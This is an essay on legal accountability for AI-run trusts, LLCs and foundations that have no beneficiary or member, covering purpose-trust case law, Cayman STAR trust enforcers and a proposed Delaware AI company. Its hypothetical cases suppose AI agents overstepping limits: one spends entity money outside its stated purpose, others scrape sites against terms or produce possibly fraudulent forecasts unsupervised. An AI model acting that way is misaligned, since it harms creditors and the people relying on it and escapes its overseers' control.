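# Who can hold an AI-run legal entity to account when it has no beneficiary or member

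## What a beneficiary or a member does, and what happens when there is none

A trust or a company lets one person manage property in which other people have a stake. Those people are the beneficiaries of the trust or the members or shareholders of the company. If the manager steals or wastes the property, the law relies mostly on them to notice and sue.

A few legal forms have no beneficiary or member. A purpose trust exists to advance some aim and has no beneficiary. Foundations can exist without owners. Some lawyers argue that a limited liability company, a common American business form, can continue to exist after its last owner leaves. In some decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs (groups or funds that run at least partly on blockchain software), it is unclear who the members are, or whether there are any.

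AI agents make the gap more pressing. An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions with little human supervision. It can make the day-to-day decisions of a legal entity, such as which customers to take on, which bills to pay and what to spend money on. When it does, the entity is AI-run, whoever owns it. If the entity has no beneficiary and no member, it is not obvious who could go to court over the misuse of its money.

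### Trusts, companies and LLCs

A trust begins when one person, the settlor, hands property to another, the trustee, to manage for a beneficiary. Suppose a grandmother gives her lawyer $100,000 to hold for a grandchild's education. The lawyer becomes the legal owner of the money and can open accounts and sign contracts with it, but may not treat it as the lawyer's own. A trustee owes the beneficiary a fiduciary duty, a duty to act loyally and carefully for another person (or, in some structures, for a purpose). If the lawyer lends the money to a business the lawyer owns, the grandchild can sue.

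A company needs no trustee because the law treats it as a person, so it owns its property directly. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations. These commonly include owning property, making contracts, and suing or being sued in one's own name. The bundle varies between kinds of legal person, and a corporation does not have all the rights of a human being.

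A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American entity that its owners, called members, run largely by private agreement. The contract that sets its internal rules is called the operating agreement. Members have limited liability, which means that creditors ordinarily cannot collect the LLC's unpaid debts from them personally. The Law Commission notes that limited liability has a reputation as a "privilege", which English companies receive in return for registering with the state, naming their directors and the people with significant control over them, and filing annual accounts.

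### Four needs

Holding a manager to account requires access to information, a person with legal standing, a useful remedy, and a defendant with something to lose. If any one of these is missing, the other three may achieve very little.

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular matter before a court. If a trustee empties a trust, a beneficiary has standing to sue, but a neighbor who hears about it does not, even with good evidence. American trust law also defines a breach of trust by reference to the beneficiary. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000) is a model law for state legislatures. Illinois's trust code follows it and, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Liability of Trustees and Rights of Persons Dealing With Trustee*, defines a breach of trust as a trustee's violation of a duty owed to a beneficiary. Read literally, this means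 a trustee cannot commit a breach of trust if there is no beneficiary. English judges went further and, with few exceptions, refused to uphold private purpose trusts, which are created for a purpose rather than for beneficiaries.

Members of an LLC, like shareholders of a corporation, have a less direct claim than beneficiaries. A manager who wastes company money wrongs the company, so the company would normally be the one to sue, but the manager may well control whether it does. The usual solution is a derivative suit, in which a member sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

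Standing to sue helps only someone who suspects that something is wrong. Trustees therefore have to account to beneficiaries for receipts and payments, and members can usually inspect a company's books, though an operating agreement may narrow that right. Beneficiaries and members also notice when money they expect doesn't arrive. A beneficiary who doesn't receive a quarterly payment will ask why, even though no statute requires it.

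Under the Illinois provision that LegalFix reproduces, a judge can compel the trustee to perform, forbid a future breach, order repayment or the return of property, demand an account, or appoint a special fiduciary to take possession of trust property. A settlor can exclude some of these remedies in advance. On March 19, 1997, in *Armitage v Nurse*, the English Court of Appeal upheld a clause that freed trustees from liability for any loss not caused by their own actual fraud, as The Independent's *Clause excluding trustees' liability valid* reported. Under that clause, a beneficiary could recover nothing even after proving that the trustee was extremely careless.

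Under American law, the terms of a trust cannot override certain rules. Those listed in the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111*, which adopts the model code, include the trustee's duty to act in good faith and in accordance with the trust's purposes, and the requirement that a trust be for the benefit of its beneficiaries. The second rule again assumes that the trust has beneficiaries.

The last need, a defendant with something to lose, is easy to forget because human managers nearly always meet it. A trustee or director typically has savings, and perhaps a house or a professional license, and the prospect of losing them deters a good deal of misconduct without anyone going to court. If the defendant has nothing, a claimant who wins on every point still can't collect any money.

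Beneficiaries and members normally have the standing to sue and provide the information a claim needs. The remedy comes instead from the courts and the terms of the arrangement, and the defendant's assets depend on who became manager.

### Why an AI agent needs a legal wrapper

An AI agent in that job brings no assets of its own and cannot be a defendant. The Law Commission says that AI systems have no separate legal personality in England and Wales, so nobody can sue or prosecute one, and a claimant has to find a human being or a company to answer for it. The Commission worries about "liability gaps", where an AI system does harm and no person is liable. It adds that autonomy makes such gaps possible but not certain, and that plenty of harm done by humans also goes uncompensated.

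*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), a legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, starts from the same premise but reaches a more reassuring conclusion. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks existing English law can generally allocate responsibility among the people and companies involved. It considers the developer or the deployer "highly likely" to be liable when an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This offers some comfort to an injured person, but it helps less when a purpose trust's money has been spent on the wrong purpose, because the taskforce was considering who compensates a victim and there may be no victim in such a case.

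Several American states have gone further and denied AI legal personality by statute. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Utah provision forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI (Counsel Stack, *Legal personhood restricted*). In Kentucky, a state representative proposed a bill in September 2026 that would also stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

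These laws are narrower than they may look. The Idaho text, in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI but leaves untouched the status of corporations and other entities that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022. An ordinary company with an AI agent making its decisions is still an ordinary company. (An entity form invented after that date might be a harder case.)

An agent owns things and makes contracts through a legal wrapper, which is a trust, company or other legal form that holds the property and signs the contracts. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that the law should encourage this. Neither is a neutral observer, since Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the proposal, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They repeat Nay's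 2023 argument that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They think a ban is unlikely to work, and that it is better to give the agent a recognizable legal identity so that there is a defined entity to hold responsible and seek damages from.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (draft bill, June 2, 2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with an AI agent as manager and exactly one member. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" where that word refers to the manager, but the company would hold the property, incur the debts and appear in court. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expected the bill to reach the legislature in 2027.

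A wrapper gives an unpaid supplier an entity to sue. If it holds enough money, it also eases a difficulty that the Law Commission raises about legal personality for AI systems, which is how they could hold assets that make a claim against them meaningful. But the wrapper does not create a claimant. Delaware's draft provides one by requiring a member, which many existing legal forms do not require.

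### Inattentive, absent by design, or dead

An AI-run entity can lack effective oversight for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ with them.

An AI-run entity may have an owner who is not paying attention. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who uses AI agents instead of staff, an example Kolt calls non-hypothetical. One agent scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for product ideas, and a third writes revenue forecasts for investors. Nobody supervises them after the initial instructions. The founder is delighted with the results and has not asked whether the scraping broke any terms of service, whether the prototype infringes a patent, or whether the forecasts amount to fraud. If the business is in an LLC that the founder owns, the founder has standing to sue and can demand any record the company keeps. The founder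 just doesn't check, and a law that made careless owners liable might change that.

An entity may also be ownerless by design. Founders choose a purpose trust or a memberless foundation because it has no beneficiary or member, perhaps to stop heirs from diverting the money or to keep it out of reach of creditors and tax authorities. Since there is no owner who could be prompted to act, oversight has to come from a substitute, such as a private enforcer or a public official, but the founder and the legislature can at least provide one at the start.

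The third possibility is that the entity had an owner, but the owner has died or, if it was a company, dissolved. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay its own server costs, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then causes harm for which no responsible person can be found. They compare the system to a ship. Under maritime law, a claimant can have the authorities arrest the ship itself, and if no owner appears to defend it, a court can order its sale to pay the judgment. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an ownerless agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

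Someone harmed by an agent is in a better position if the agent operates inside an LLC than if it has no legal entity, because they can still sue the LLC. The owner's side is less clear. A dead member's interest usually passes to an estate and then to heirs, who may not know that the company exists and may not automatically acquire the member's power to supervise it. The Delaware General Assembly draft touches on this problem in a minor provision on paperwork, which says that if an AIC has dissolved and has no member, whoever is winding up its affairs signs its filings. A customer may be unable to tell whether the owner is inattentive or dead, because the agent keeps answering its email in both cases.

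### A hypothetical case

Suppose an AI agent runs a translation business through a legal entity (a trust, an LLC or a foundation) that holds $400,000. The agent does three things wrong. It leaves a supplier's $60,000 invoice unpaid. It mistranslates the dosage on a medicine label, and a stranger who follows the label is injured. It also spends $150,000 on something outside the entity's stated purpose.

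The supplier is in a good position because it has standing under the contract, knows the bill is unpaid, and has an ordinary claim for money against a solvent defendant. The stranger has more to prove, including who translated the label and perhaps why the agent got it wrong, which the Law Commission expects to be difficult where a system's workings are opaque. But the stranger knows about the injury and has good reason to pursue it. Under English law the person or company that deployed the agent might be a second defendant.

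If the entity is an LLC with a living, attentive member, the member can respond to the misspent $150,000 by inspecting the accounts, replacing the agent and perhaps suing to get the money back. If it is an ordinary trust, the beneficiary can ask a court to make the trustee restore the fund. Without a member or beneficiary, the only outsiders left with a grievance are the supplier and the stranger. The entity has $250,000 after the misspending and $190,000 after paying the invoice. If the stranger's damages are less than that, both victims are paid in full and neither has reason to ask where the rest went. If the damages are $300,000, the stranger is $110,000 short and has a strong reason to pursue the missing money, which would have covered the gap. Even then, the stranger's complaint is about an unpaid judgment, and the entity's stated purpose matters to the stranger only as a way of finding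 more to collect.

Finding a suitable defendant is also difficult. Suing the entity to recover its own money would not help, because any payment would come out of the fund it was meant to refill. The natural defendant is the agent, which decided to spend the $150,000, but it has no assets and no legal existence. A claimant would need to recover the money from a human or corporate trustee, the person who put the agent in charge, or the recipient. Whether there is a claimant at all depends on the legal form the founder chose.

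## Why courts refused trusts that nobody could enforce

English judges have refused most private purpose trusts since 1804 under the beneficiary principle, which requires a private trust to be for identifiable people who can ask a court to enforce it. Charities are exempt because the Attorney General can sue on their behalf.

### The principle in four cases

Ann Cracherode left the residue of her estate to the Bishop of Durham on trust for "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he chose. Her next of kin, William Morice, asked the Court of Chancery to declare the gift invalid, as VanHofwegen recounts in *Morice v. The Bishop of Durham*. Liberality covers much that is not charity, so the Attorney General could not enforce the gift as a charitable trust. Sir William Grant, the judge who first heard the case, ruled against the bishop in 1804. Morris (2020), in *Private Purpose Trusts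 and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*, quotes his reason: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." Without such a person, Grant thought, the bishop could do as he liked with the money, which would make him its owner rather than a trustee. The property therefore went to the next of kin under a resulting trust, which returns property to the giver or the giver's estate when a trust fails.

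On appeal in 1805, Lord Eldon put more weight on what the court itself must be able to do. *The Performance Interest in the Law of Trusts* quotes his requirement that a court be able to review a trust, correct any mismanagement, and carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies. A court could not do this for a trust for "liberality" because it could not tell which payments counted as liberality.

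*Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) concerned a much larger fund, connected with The Observer newspaper, for purposes concerning international relations and the press. According to The Spectator's *Newspaper Trusts* (1952), it was a friendly action, meant to settle the trust's validity while its main founder was alive. Mr Justice Roxburgh struck down the provision for spending the paper's profits. The Spectator reported that he did so because the purposes were uncertain, and thought the defect easy to repair. But he also required somebody to hold an equitable right that matched the trustees' duty, as Brown and Iwobi (2025) explain in *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales*, and better drafting of the purposes could not meet that requirement. He was also uneasy about large private funds that "no court and no department of state can control", a passage quoted in Wilde's *Trusts of imperfect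 obligation* (2022).

Francis Leahy, a grazier in New South Wales, left a grazing property on trust for whichever order of nuns, or the Christian Brothers, his executors selected. Some orders of nuns are contemplative, and the law did not regard those as charitable. In the High Court of Australia's *Attorney-General (N.S.W.) v. Donnelly* (1958), a majority avoided the difficulty by reading the clause as a gift to the individual members of the chosen order. The Privy Council disagreed in 1959. Forsyth (1959), in *Leahy v. Attorney-General for New South Wales*, lists what persuaded the judges: the gift was of land, it was to an order as an order, and the members might be numerous and scattered over the world. Leahy had meant to support the order's continuing work, which is a purpose, and "a purpose or object cannot sue", as quoted in the case digest *Leahy v Attorney-General of New South Wales*.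 A state statute saved the gift, but only by removing contemplative orders from the executors' choice. After *Leahy*, it was no longer enough to ask only whether such a gift would last too long, as Forsyth says several earlier courts had done, ignoring the *Morice* rule.

The Court of Appeal then refused to extend the exceptions in *Re Endacott* (1960). A testator had left money for "some useful memorial to myself", which might have meant a bench, a clock or a village hall. The judges accepted that older decisions had allowed trusts for tombs and monuments, but Lord Evershed would not go further because that would allow trusts for an almost limitless range of private purposes.

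### What an enforcer would cure

These judgments combine several objections. One is that nobody can ask for the trust to be performed. The founder can answer that objection, at least in theory, by appointing an enforcer, a person whose job is to make the trustee keep to the terms.

Naming an enforcer does not fix a vague purpose. Suppose Cracherode had appointed her brother to hold the bishop to the purpose of liberality. If the two men disagreed about a donation, a judge would still have no standard for choosing between them, and letting the brother decide would give him the same uncontrolled discretion that Grant objected to in the bishop. A founder has to describe the purpose more precisely.

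Appointing an enforcer doesn't limit how long a trust can last either. Judges dislike arrangements that keep property out of circulation indefinitely, so an otherwise valid private purpose trust may last only for the lifetime of a specified living person plus 21 years, or for 21 years if the trust document names nobody. Parliament set a 125-year limit for most trusts in 2009 but, as Brown and Iwobi point out, left purpose trusts under the old rule. An enforcer could make the problem slightly worse, because the enforcer's post depends on the trust continuing.

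Courts can also strike down a purpose simply because it is wasteful, though they rarely do. In *Brown v Burdett* (1882) a testator wanted his trustees to block up nearly all the rooms of a house for 20 years. Morris thinks the best justification for refusing is that other people lose the use of the property for no good reason. Appointing an enforcer would not have met that objection, because the enforcer's job would have been to keep the rooms shut.

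### Horses, tombs and a sports ground

English courts tolerate a few private purpose trusts that nobody can enforce, known as trusts of imperfect obligation. Wilde lists trusts for monuments and graves, for particular animals and, probably, for private religious ceremonies for the dead. The painter J. M. W. Turner validly left money for a monument to himself in St Paul's Cathedral, and another testator provided for a monument to his wife's first husband. Wilde prefers the explanation that judges upheld these trusts because ordinary people expect them to be valid.

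The trustee of such a trust can choose whether to build the monument. If the trustee declines, no court will order them to build it, and the money goes back to the estate.

Some writers find an enforcement mechanism in *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), which concerned a gift of £50 a year for the upkeep of a testator's favorite black mare. The court released the money once the trustee promised to look after the mare, and it allowed the residuary legatee, the person entitled to the rest of the estate, to return to court if the trustee broke the promise. In 1934 a judge used the same kind of order to uphold a trust for fox-hunting, with a Cambridge college as the interested party. Wilde doubts that such orders achieve much. They are rare, the courts never specified what the legatee could ask for, and a court that will not order performance directly is unlikely to do so indirectly.

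The legatee also has the wrong incentives. Morris, citing an earlier writer, McKay, notes that money not spent on the purpose goes to the legatee. A legatee would therefore watch closely for a trustee who steals money meant for the horse's hay, but has no financial reason to complain about one who underfeeds the horse.

In *Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969), Mr Justice Goff upheld a trust of land for use as a sports ground. HH Martyn, a Cheltenham company, had set it up in 1936, primarily for its employees and secondarily for anyone else the trustees admitted. The trust was to end 21 years after the last of certain named people died. The employees had no property right in the ground, but they were identifiable people who benefited directly or indirectly from its use, and he held that this gave them standing to make the trustees follow the deed.

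Morris thinks Goff was wrong. *Endacott* had closed the list of exceptions a few years before, and employees who paid twopence a week to use the ground had very little money at stake. A later judge, Mr Justice Vinelott, tried to reconcile the case with earlier law by treating it as an ordinary trust for the employees as a group. Morris replies that the employees could then have joined together, ended the trust and taken the land, which the company plainly did not want. But no court has overruled *Denley*, and the High Court relied on it as recently as 2020. The decision also has a practical advantage, because people who use a sports ground soon notice if they are shut out.

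### Does somebody have to own the benefit?

David Hayton, a leading English trusts scholar, argued that the cases require only an obligation that somebody, not necessarily a beneficiary, can enforce. The wording of *Morice* gives his argument some support. CULS's *Do proponents of the human beneficiary principle misunderstand the fundamental principles*, an article in a student law journal, credits McFarlane with observing that Grant asked for a person who could enforce the trust and did not clearly say that this person must be a beneficiary. The article adds that no English court has considered a purpose trust with an express enforcer. Brown and Iwobi, who favor legislation, point to charities, where the Attorney General enforces trusts without any beneficial right to the property. Parkinson (2003), in *Reconceptualising the Express Trust*, reaches a compatible view on theoretical grounds,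 treating a trust as a kind of obligation rather than a way of dividing ownership.

Paul Matthews replied that a trust consists of a duty and a matching right, and that an enforcer with no interest in the property turns the trust into something like a contract. This objection matters more when creditors are involved, though by itself it seems weak, since contracts are enforceable too. A trustee's personal creditors cannot take trust property, so if a founder could get that protection by appointing a friend as enforcer, the founder could easily put money out of creditors' reach.

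Matthews's side also cites *Armitage v Nurse*, where Lord Justice Millett said that if beneficiaries have no enforceable rights, there is no trust. But he was deciding how far a clause could reduce the duties owed to an existing beneficiary, so his remark is weak authority on a trust designed to have an enforcer instead of beneficiaries.

A more practical worry, which Morris raises, is that the enforcer may neglect the job or conspire with the trustee to steal the fund. A second enforcer could watch the first, but would need watching too. Oversight has to end somewhere, though, and two people are usually harder to corrupt than one. The advantage of having a beneficiary is that oversight ends with someone who bears the loss.

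Some writers hold that the benefit of property must always belong to somebody. Clover Alcolea (2024), in *The Nature of the Trust*, holds that a trust separates the right to manage property from the right to benefit from it, and that ownerless property would be an absurdity. Smith (2018), in *Give the People What They Want?*, points out that a pure purpose trust gives a beneficiary's usual rights to nobody, and argues that its economic effect is a fund that no one owns. Charitable trusts also have no beneficiaries in the strict sense, which is a problem for the claim that such an arrangement is impossible. Smith's argument is better read as one about responsibility. In his view, people should normally answer for what they do with property, and anyone who wants an exception has to justify it. Charities offer public benefit and accept public supervision in return for their exception, while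 a private founder may do neither.

The hardest argument for Hayton to answer is that an enforcer who forgives a trustee's breach gives up money that never belonged to the enforcer. Beneficiaries who do so give up their own. If a trustee wastes $10,000 of a grandchild's education fund, the grandchild, once adult, can decide to let it go. Adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the trust property can even end the trust and take the property, under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841).

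So an enforcer must ordinarily have a duty to act on a breach. Kelvin Low, in a 2018 chapter on the "missing right to forego enforcement", concludes that nobody holds the right that corresponds to this duty. Charities avoid this problem because the official who enforces them has a duty under public law. If the enforcer is instead free to forgive a breach, the enforcer and trustee can agree to disregard the purpose, and together they have the uncontrolled power that Grant regarded as ownership.

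Reformers have suggested backup enforcers. Brown and Pawlowski (2019), in *Enforcing Private Purpose Trusts*, discuss having the founder serve as residuary enforcer or appoint someone else. Gillen (2016), in *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement*, would let founders name possible enforcers and let courts give other people standing, unless the founder objected. Giving courts that power seems safer than relying on the founder, because founders die. Morris also warns that a founder who keeps extensive powers through the enforcer's role may have created only a sham trust.

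### A trust "to operate this AI agent"

Suppose the founder of the translation business gives the $400,000 to an English trustee on trust "to operate this AI agent". The agent cannot sue, because it is not a legal person, and nobody else has a right to make the trustee operate it. An English court would therefore probably refuse the trust unless a statute allowed it.

A commercial translation business is not a charity, and adding some good works to the purposes would not make it one. Estates Gazette's *Philippe and others v Cameron and others* reports that in 2012 the High Court held a trust connected with a church tennis club invalid because its purposes were not wholly charitable. Software is not on the closed list, even if keeping an agent running may look like keeping a mare. The time limit would also be awkward. One judge upheld a trust for a cat on the reasoning that cats live about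 16 years, which Morris finds very questionable, and an AI agent has no natural lifespan. The wording is also uncertain, because an agent may no longer be "this" agent if the developer replaces the underlying model.

A good lawyer could fix the wording and add an end date. The lawyer could also name an enforcer, but would then be asking a judge to accept Hayton's argument for the first time, contrary to *Astor* and *Endacott*. If the argument failed, the court would not save the invalid trust by treating it as a mere power to spend money on the agent.

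*Denley* offers a narrower exception. If the trust existed to provide free translations for the staff of a named hospital, those staff might have standing to enforce it. They would notice if the translations stopped or became unreliable, but they would be much less likely to notice $150,000 spent on something else while the service continued.

If the court refused the trust, the trustee would hold what remained of the fund for the founder or the founder's estate. The money would then have an owner who could demand an account and sue over the $150,000. But somebody would first have to challenge the trust in court. William Morice did so because he stood to inherit, and a founder's heirs would have the same motive if they knew the trust existed.

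## The private enforcer: Cayman STAR trusts

The Cayman Islands settled by statute the question that English courts have left open. Under the Special Trusts Alternative Regime (STAR), in force since November 1997, a founder can create a trust for almost any lawful purpose, as long as someone has the job of enforcing it. This enforcer need not have any stake in the property, much as Hayton suggested for English law.

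The rules for STAR trusts are in Part VIII of the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020). A 2021 revision renamed it the Trusts Act, and *Hat trick* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Carey Olsen, still cited that revision in June 2026. The central provisions on enforcers have the same wording in both versions, at least where judges have quoted them from the 2021 revision.

### What a founder can set up

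A STAR trust must be created in a written document that declares that Part VIII applies. Its objects may be people, purposes or both. The purposes need not be charitable, but they must be lawful and not contrary to public policy. The trust cannot hold Cayman land, though it can own a company that does.

A vague purpose does not automatically make the trust void. The founder can give the trustee or someone else the power to decide what the purpose means. If it is still unclear, a court can rewrite the trust or draw up a plan for running it, and may declare it void only where the evidence does not show what the founder generally intended. Ann Cracherode's gift for "benevolence and liberality" might well have survived under this rule. A trust "to operate this AI agent" would probably survive too, since the founder could name someone to decide whether a replacement model still counts as the same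 agent.

The developer might later withdraw the model, leaving the agent unable to run. If carrying out a STAR trust becomes impossible, impracticable or unlawful, or the trust becomes so out of date that it no longer achieves its general intent, the trustee must ask the court to reform it, unless the trust document has its own procedure. The court looks for a substitute consistent with the founder's general intent, known as the cy-près approach. If it finds none, the trustee must treat the trust as having failed, and the money would ordinarily go back to the founder or the founder's estate.

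### The enforcer's job

The trust document can name the enforcer or set out how to choose one, and a court can also appoint one. The enforcer may be an individual or a company, according to Carey Olsen's *Written the STARs*.

Part VIII allows a founder to give the enforcer either a right or a duty to sue. Unless the founder shows a different intention, the enforcer has a fiduciary duty to act responsibly and to try to see that the trustee carries out the trust properly. On its own, this would let a founder choose an enforcer who is free to do nothing, which is close to the problem Low identified. Another provision mostly prevents this by requiring the trustee to go to court unless the trust has at least one enforcer of full legal capacity who either is a beneficiary or has a duty to enforce and is fit and willing to carry it out. A beneficiary can have a right without a duty, presumably because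 self-interest will motivate them to enforce the trust, but a trust that benefits nobody in particular needs an enforcer with a duty.

If no such enforcer is left, the trustee has 30 days to apply to the Grand Court, the islands' main trial court. The trustee can ask the court to appoint a new enforcer, direct how the trust is run, or make some other order. A trustee who knowingly fails to apply commits an offense and faces a fine of $10,000.

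Only a trustee or an enforcer can ask the court to fill the vacancy under this provision. If the sole enforcer dies, the trustee may prefer not to apply, and the founder's family and the trust's customers have no right to request a replacement.

An enforcer has the same rights as the beneficiary of an ordinary trust to know the trust's terms, receive information from the trustee about its administration, and inspect and copy trust documents. After a breach, the enforcer has a beneficiary's remedies against the trustee and third parties, but exercises them on behalf of the trust, so any money recovered goes back into the fund. The fund covers expenses the enforcer properly incurs in carrying out the duty.

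All these rights are subject to the terms of the enforcer's appointment. Part VIII sets no express minimum, so a founder could appoint an enforcer who may see only the annual accounts. It is uncertain whether a Cayman judge would accept an enforcer with almost no rights, because Lord Justice Millett insisted on enforceable rights in *Armitage v Nurse*.

Founders have less freedom over the trustee. According to an article on Mondaq, at least one trustee must be a trust company licensed in Cayman, unless the court allows an exception. The trustee must keep a record at that company's Cayman office of the trust's terms, the identity of the enforcers, the property held at the end of each accounting year, and every distribution or other use of trust property. Anyone who knowingly administers the trust without a licensed company, except to fix the problem or protect the property in the meantime,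 risks up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. A trustee faces the same maximum for accepting property without taking steps to make sure the founder understands who will be able to enforce the trust, a far more severe penalty than the one for failing to replace an enforcer who has died.

The trustee also cannot escape an enforcer by moving the trust abroad, because the trust can switch to another country's law only if that law would recognize both the trust and the enforcers' standing.

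### Why a named beneficiary cannot sue

Under Part VIII a beneficiary "does not, as such, have standing to enforce the trust" and has no enforceable right to the property. The words "as such" matter because the founder can appoint a beneficiary as enforcer, and that person can then sue as enforcer.

The statute defines a beneficiary as anyone who will or may gain from the trust, directly or indirectly. An indirect benefit was enough for standing in *Re Denley*, but it is not enough under the statute. If a STAR trust provided free translations to a hospital's staff, the staff would be beneficiaries but could not enforce the trust.

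Founders often want to limit what beneficiaries can learn or contest. Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025) says one attraction of these trusts is that they suit founders who want to limit what family members learn about the trust. In the G Trust litigation, the enforcer's lawyer told the court that a well-known reason for choosing a STAR trust is to prevent hostile litigation by beneficiaries. In a STAR trust with beneficiaries, the enforcer therefore serves partly to reduce the number of people who can complain.

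That litigation tested how much a beneficiary can still do. The trust had two rival groups of beneficiaries, the A group (the founder and family) and the B group. A related dispute was under way in Hong Kong. Carey Olsen's *Muted voices* recounts that the trustee thought a supplementary deed might need correcting to make clear who the beneficiaries were. Mr Justice Kawaley at first suggested that if anyone needed to argue against the correction, the B group should do it, and the trust should pay the B group's costs.

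The trustee, the enforcer and the A group objected, arguing that if the court needed an opponent, the enforcer was the right one. The B group pointed out that the enforcer had already indicated support for the trustee and was not a party to the Hong Kong case.

Kawaley withdrew his suggestion on February 1, 2024, in the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands' ruling *In the Matter of the G Trust*. He held that Cayman law does not automatically require an opposing argument when someone asks a court to correct a deed, and that being a beneficiary of a STAR trust was not a good enough reason to be given the task of making one. The B group could take part in the hearing, but he accepted that a beneficiary's voice in a STAR trust is "far more muted" than in an ordinary one.

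Carey Olsen interprets the ruling as making the enforcer the appropriate opponent, which goes a little further than the judge did. The judge left it to the court hearing the correction application to decide whether anyone should argue the other side, who it should be, and who should pay. He also did not decide the B group's best argument, that this enforcer was too close to the trustee.

By December 2024, the B group had agreed not to oppose an order that it pay the enforcer's and the A group's costs of an anti-suit application (a request to stop someone litigating elsewhere), according to the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands' *Re G Trust* (2024).

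### An enforcer who asks permission

In *AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited* (2024), decided by the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, the enforcer's role was closer to management. JTC was the trustee of a purpose trust and held shares central to the trust's purpose. The trust document required JTC to exercise the rights attached to the shares as the enforcer instructed in writing. The enforcer had decided on an instruction he considered "momentous" and wanted the court's approval before giving it. The published reasons do not identify the company or the instruction.

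Cayman law already let trustees ask for this kind of approval. Kawaley held that Part VIII extends the same right to enforcers, in what appears to be the first published judgment on the point. The court asks four questions:

1. Does the enforcer have the power to do what is proposed?
2. Has the enforcer genuinely concluded that it is in the interests of the trust and any beneficiaries, or that it furthers the trust's purposes?
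3. Would a reasonable enforcer reach that conclusion?
4. Does the enforcer have a conflict of interest that prevents the court from giving approval?

He found for the enforcer on all four. He approved the decision on February 12, 2024, the day of the hearing, and gave his reasons on April 26. The enforcer had deliberated carefully, taken legal advice and told the court about potential conflicts of interest.

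Approval protects the enforcer from a later claim. Aleisha Brown explains in *STAR Trusts* that the law treats an enforcer who follows this procedure as having discharged the relevant duty, but an enforcer who did not make full disclosure to the court loses that protection. The third question is the important one, and the test is fairly lenient because the judge asks whether the decision was reasonable, not whether it was the best one.

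Only the enforcer and the trustee had lawyers at the hearing. In a trust with no beneficiaries, nobody else may have had an obvious claim to attend. The judge therefore depended heavily on what the enforcer chose to disclose, which is a good reason to make the protection conditional on honesty.

The arrangement also lets the enforcer direct the trustee it is supposed to hold to account. An enforcer who tells the trustee how to use the shares is unlikely to sue the trustee for complying, so someone else has to challenge a bad instruction.

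### Who can act against the enforcer

Part VIII deals with this problem expressly, though the people it relies on may not want to act.

| What has gone wrong | Who can go to court |
|---|---|
| The trustee has misused the property | An enforcer, a co-trustee or a successor trustee |
| An enforcer has neglected a duty to enforce | The trustee, another enforcer, or anyone the trust document expressly authorizes |
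| No suitable enforcer is left | The trustee, who must apply within 30 days, or any remaining enforcer |
| The purpose has become impossible or obsolete | The trustee, who must apply unless the trust is reformed under its own terms |

In the simplest arrangement, there is one trustee and one enforcer, and nobody else is authorized to sue, so each can be sued only by the other. A trustee who has misspent money has no reason to complain about an inattentive enforcer. The enforcer, in turn, may have no reason to start an unpleasant lawsuit against a trustee the founder trusted.

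The founder picks the enforcer, and Part VIII does not require the enforcer to be independent of the founder, the trustee or whoever manages the business. A founder could choose a cousin, or a firm that gets much of its work from the trustee. If an enforcer with a duty to enforce proves unfit, a court can appoint someone else, but only if the trustee or an enforcer applies.

*Reasons for Beddoe Order* (2021), from the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, concerns a STAR trust that Boris Mints set up for himself and his family. Two banks were seeking to recover the assets he had put into it, and the trustee asked the court whether to contest their claims in England. Three beneficiaries supported an active response and gave evidence for it, but the enforcer took no position. The court ordered the trust to pay the enforcer's costs along with those of the trustee and the beneficiaries.

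Neutrality may have been entirely proper there, since the claim came from outsiders and the trustee had also formally adopted a neutral stance. But the evidence came from the people with money at stake, even though they had no standing to enforce the trust, and a trust with only a purpose has no such people to supply it.

There appears to be no published judgment in which a STAR enforcer sued a trustee for breach of trust. This is only weak evidence that enforcers are idle, since trustees may have behaved well or settled, and the courts hear many trust cases in private. But it means nobody can cite a decided case in which an enforcer recovered stolen or misspent money.

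Collas Crill, a law firm that advises on these trusts, acknowledges that critics have questioned whether enforcers are effective. It attributes the criticism to a limited understanding of STAR trusts and replies that an enforcer can hold a trustee to account much as a beneficiary can. The firm is right about the enforcer's powers but doesn't explain why an enforcer would use them. Paul Matthews raises a separate objection, that an enforcer makes a trust resemble a contract. The statute settles this for Cayman courts, but a judge elsewhere might still have to decide whether to treat the arrangement as a trust.

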